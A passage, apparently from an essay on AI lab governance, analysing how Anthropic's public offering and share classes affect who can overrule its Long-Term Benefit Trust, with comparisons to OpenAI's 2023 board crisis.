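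The public offering has changed who could overrule the Trust. Public shareholders now have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they could not win unless the founders joined them or disagreed among themselves. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees side with them. Employees other than the founders will hold Class E shares, which pay nothing and carry votes on only a few matters.

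This partly addresses AI Lab Watch's worry about large investors, since Amazon and Google have no general vote. It also weakens Fried's reason for trusting the arrangement, because outside investors can no longer restrain the trustees on their own. The founders can, but they also run the company, and the trustees are supposed to be able to resist management.

Giving employees a part in the decision formalizes the influence that OpenAI's employees had in 2023. Anthropic's staff know more about its models than outside investors do, and some of them would probably refuse to vote against a trustee who had good evidence of danger. But many of them also own shares in the company. They could better judge a dispute if the trustees had to publish their reasons before any vote, which OpenAI's directors did not do when they dismissed Altman.
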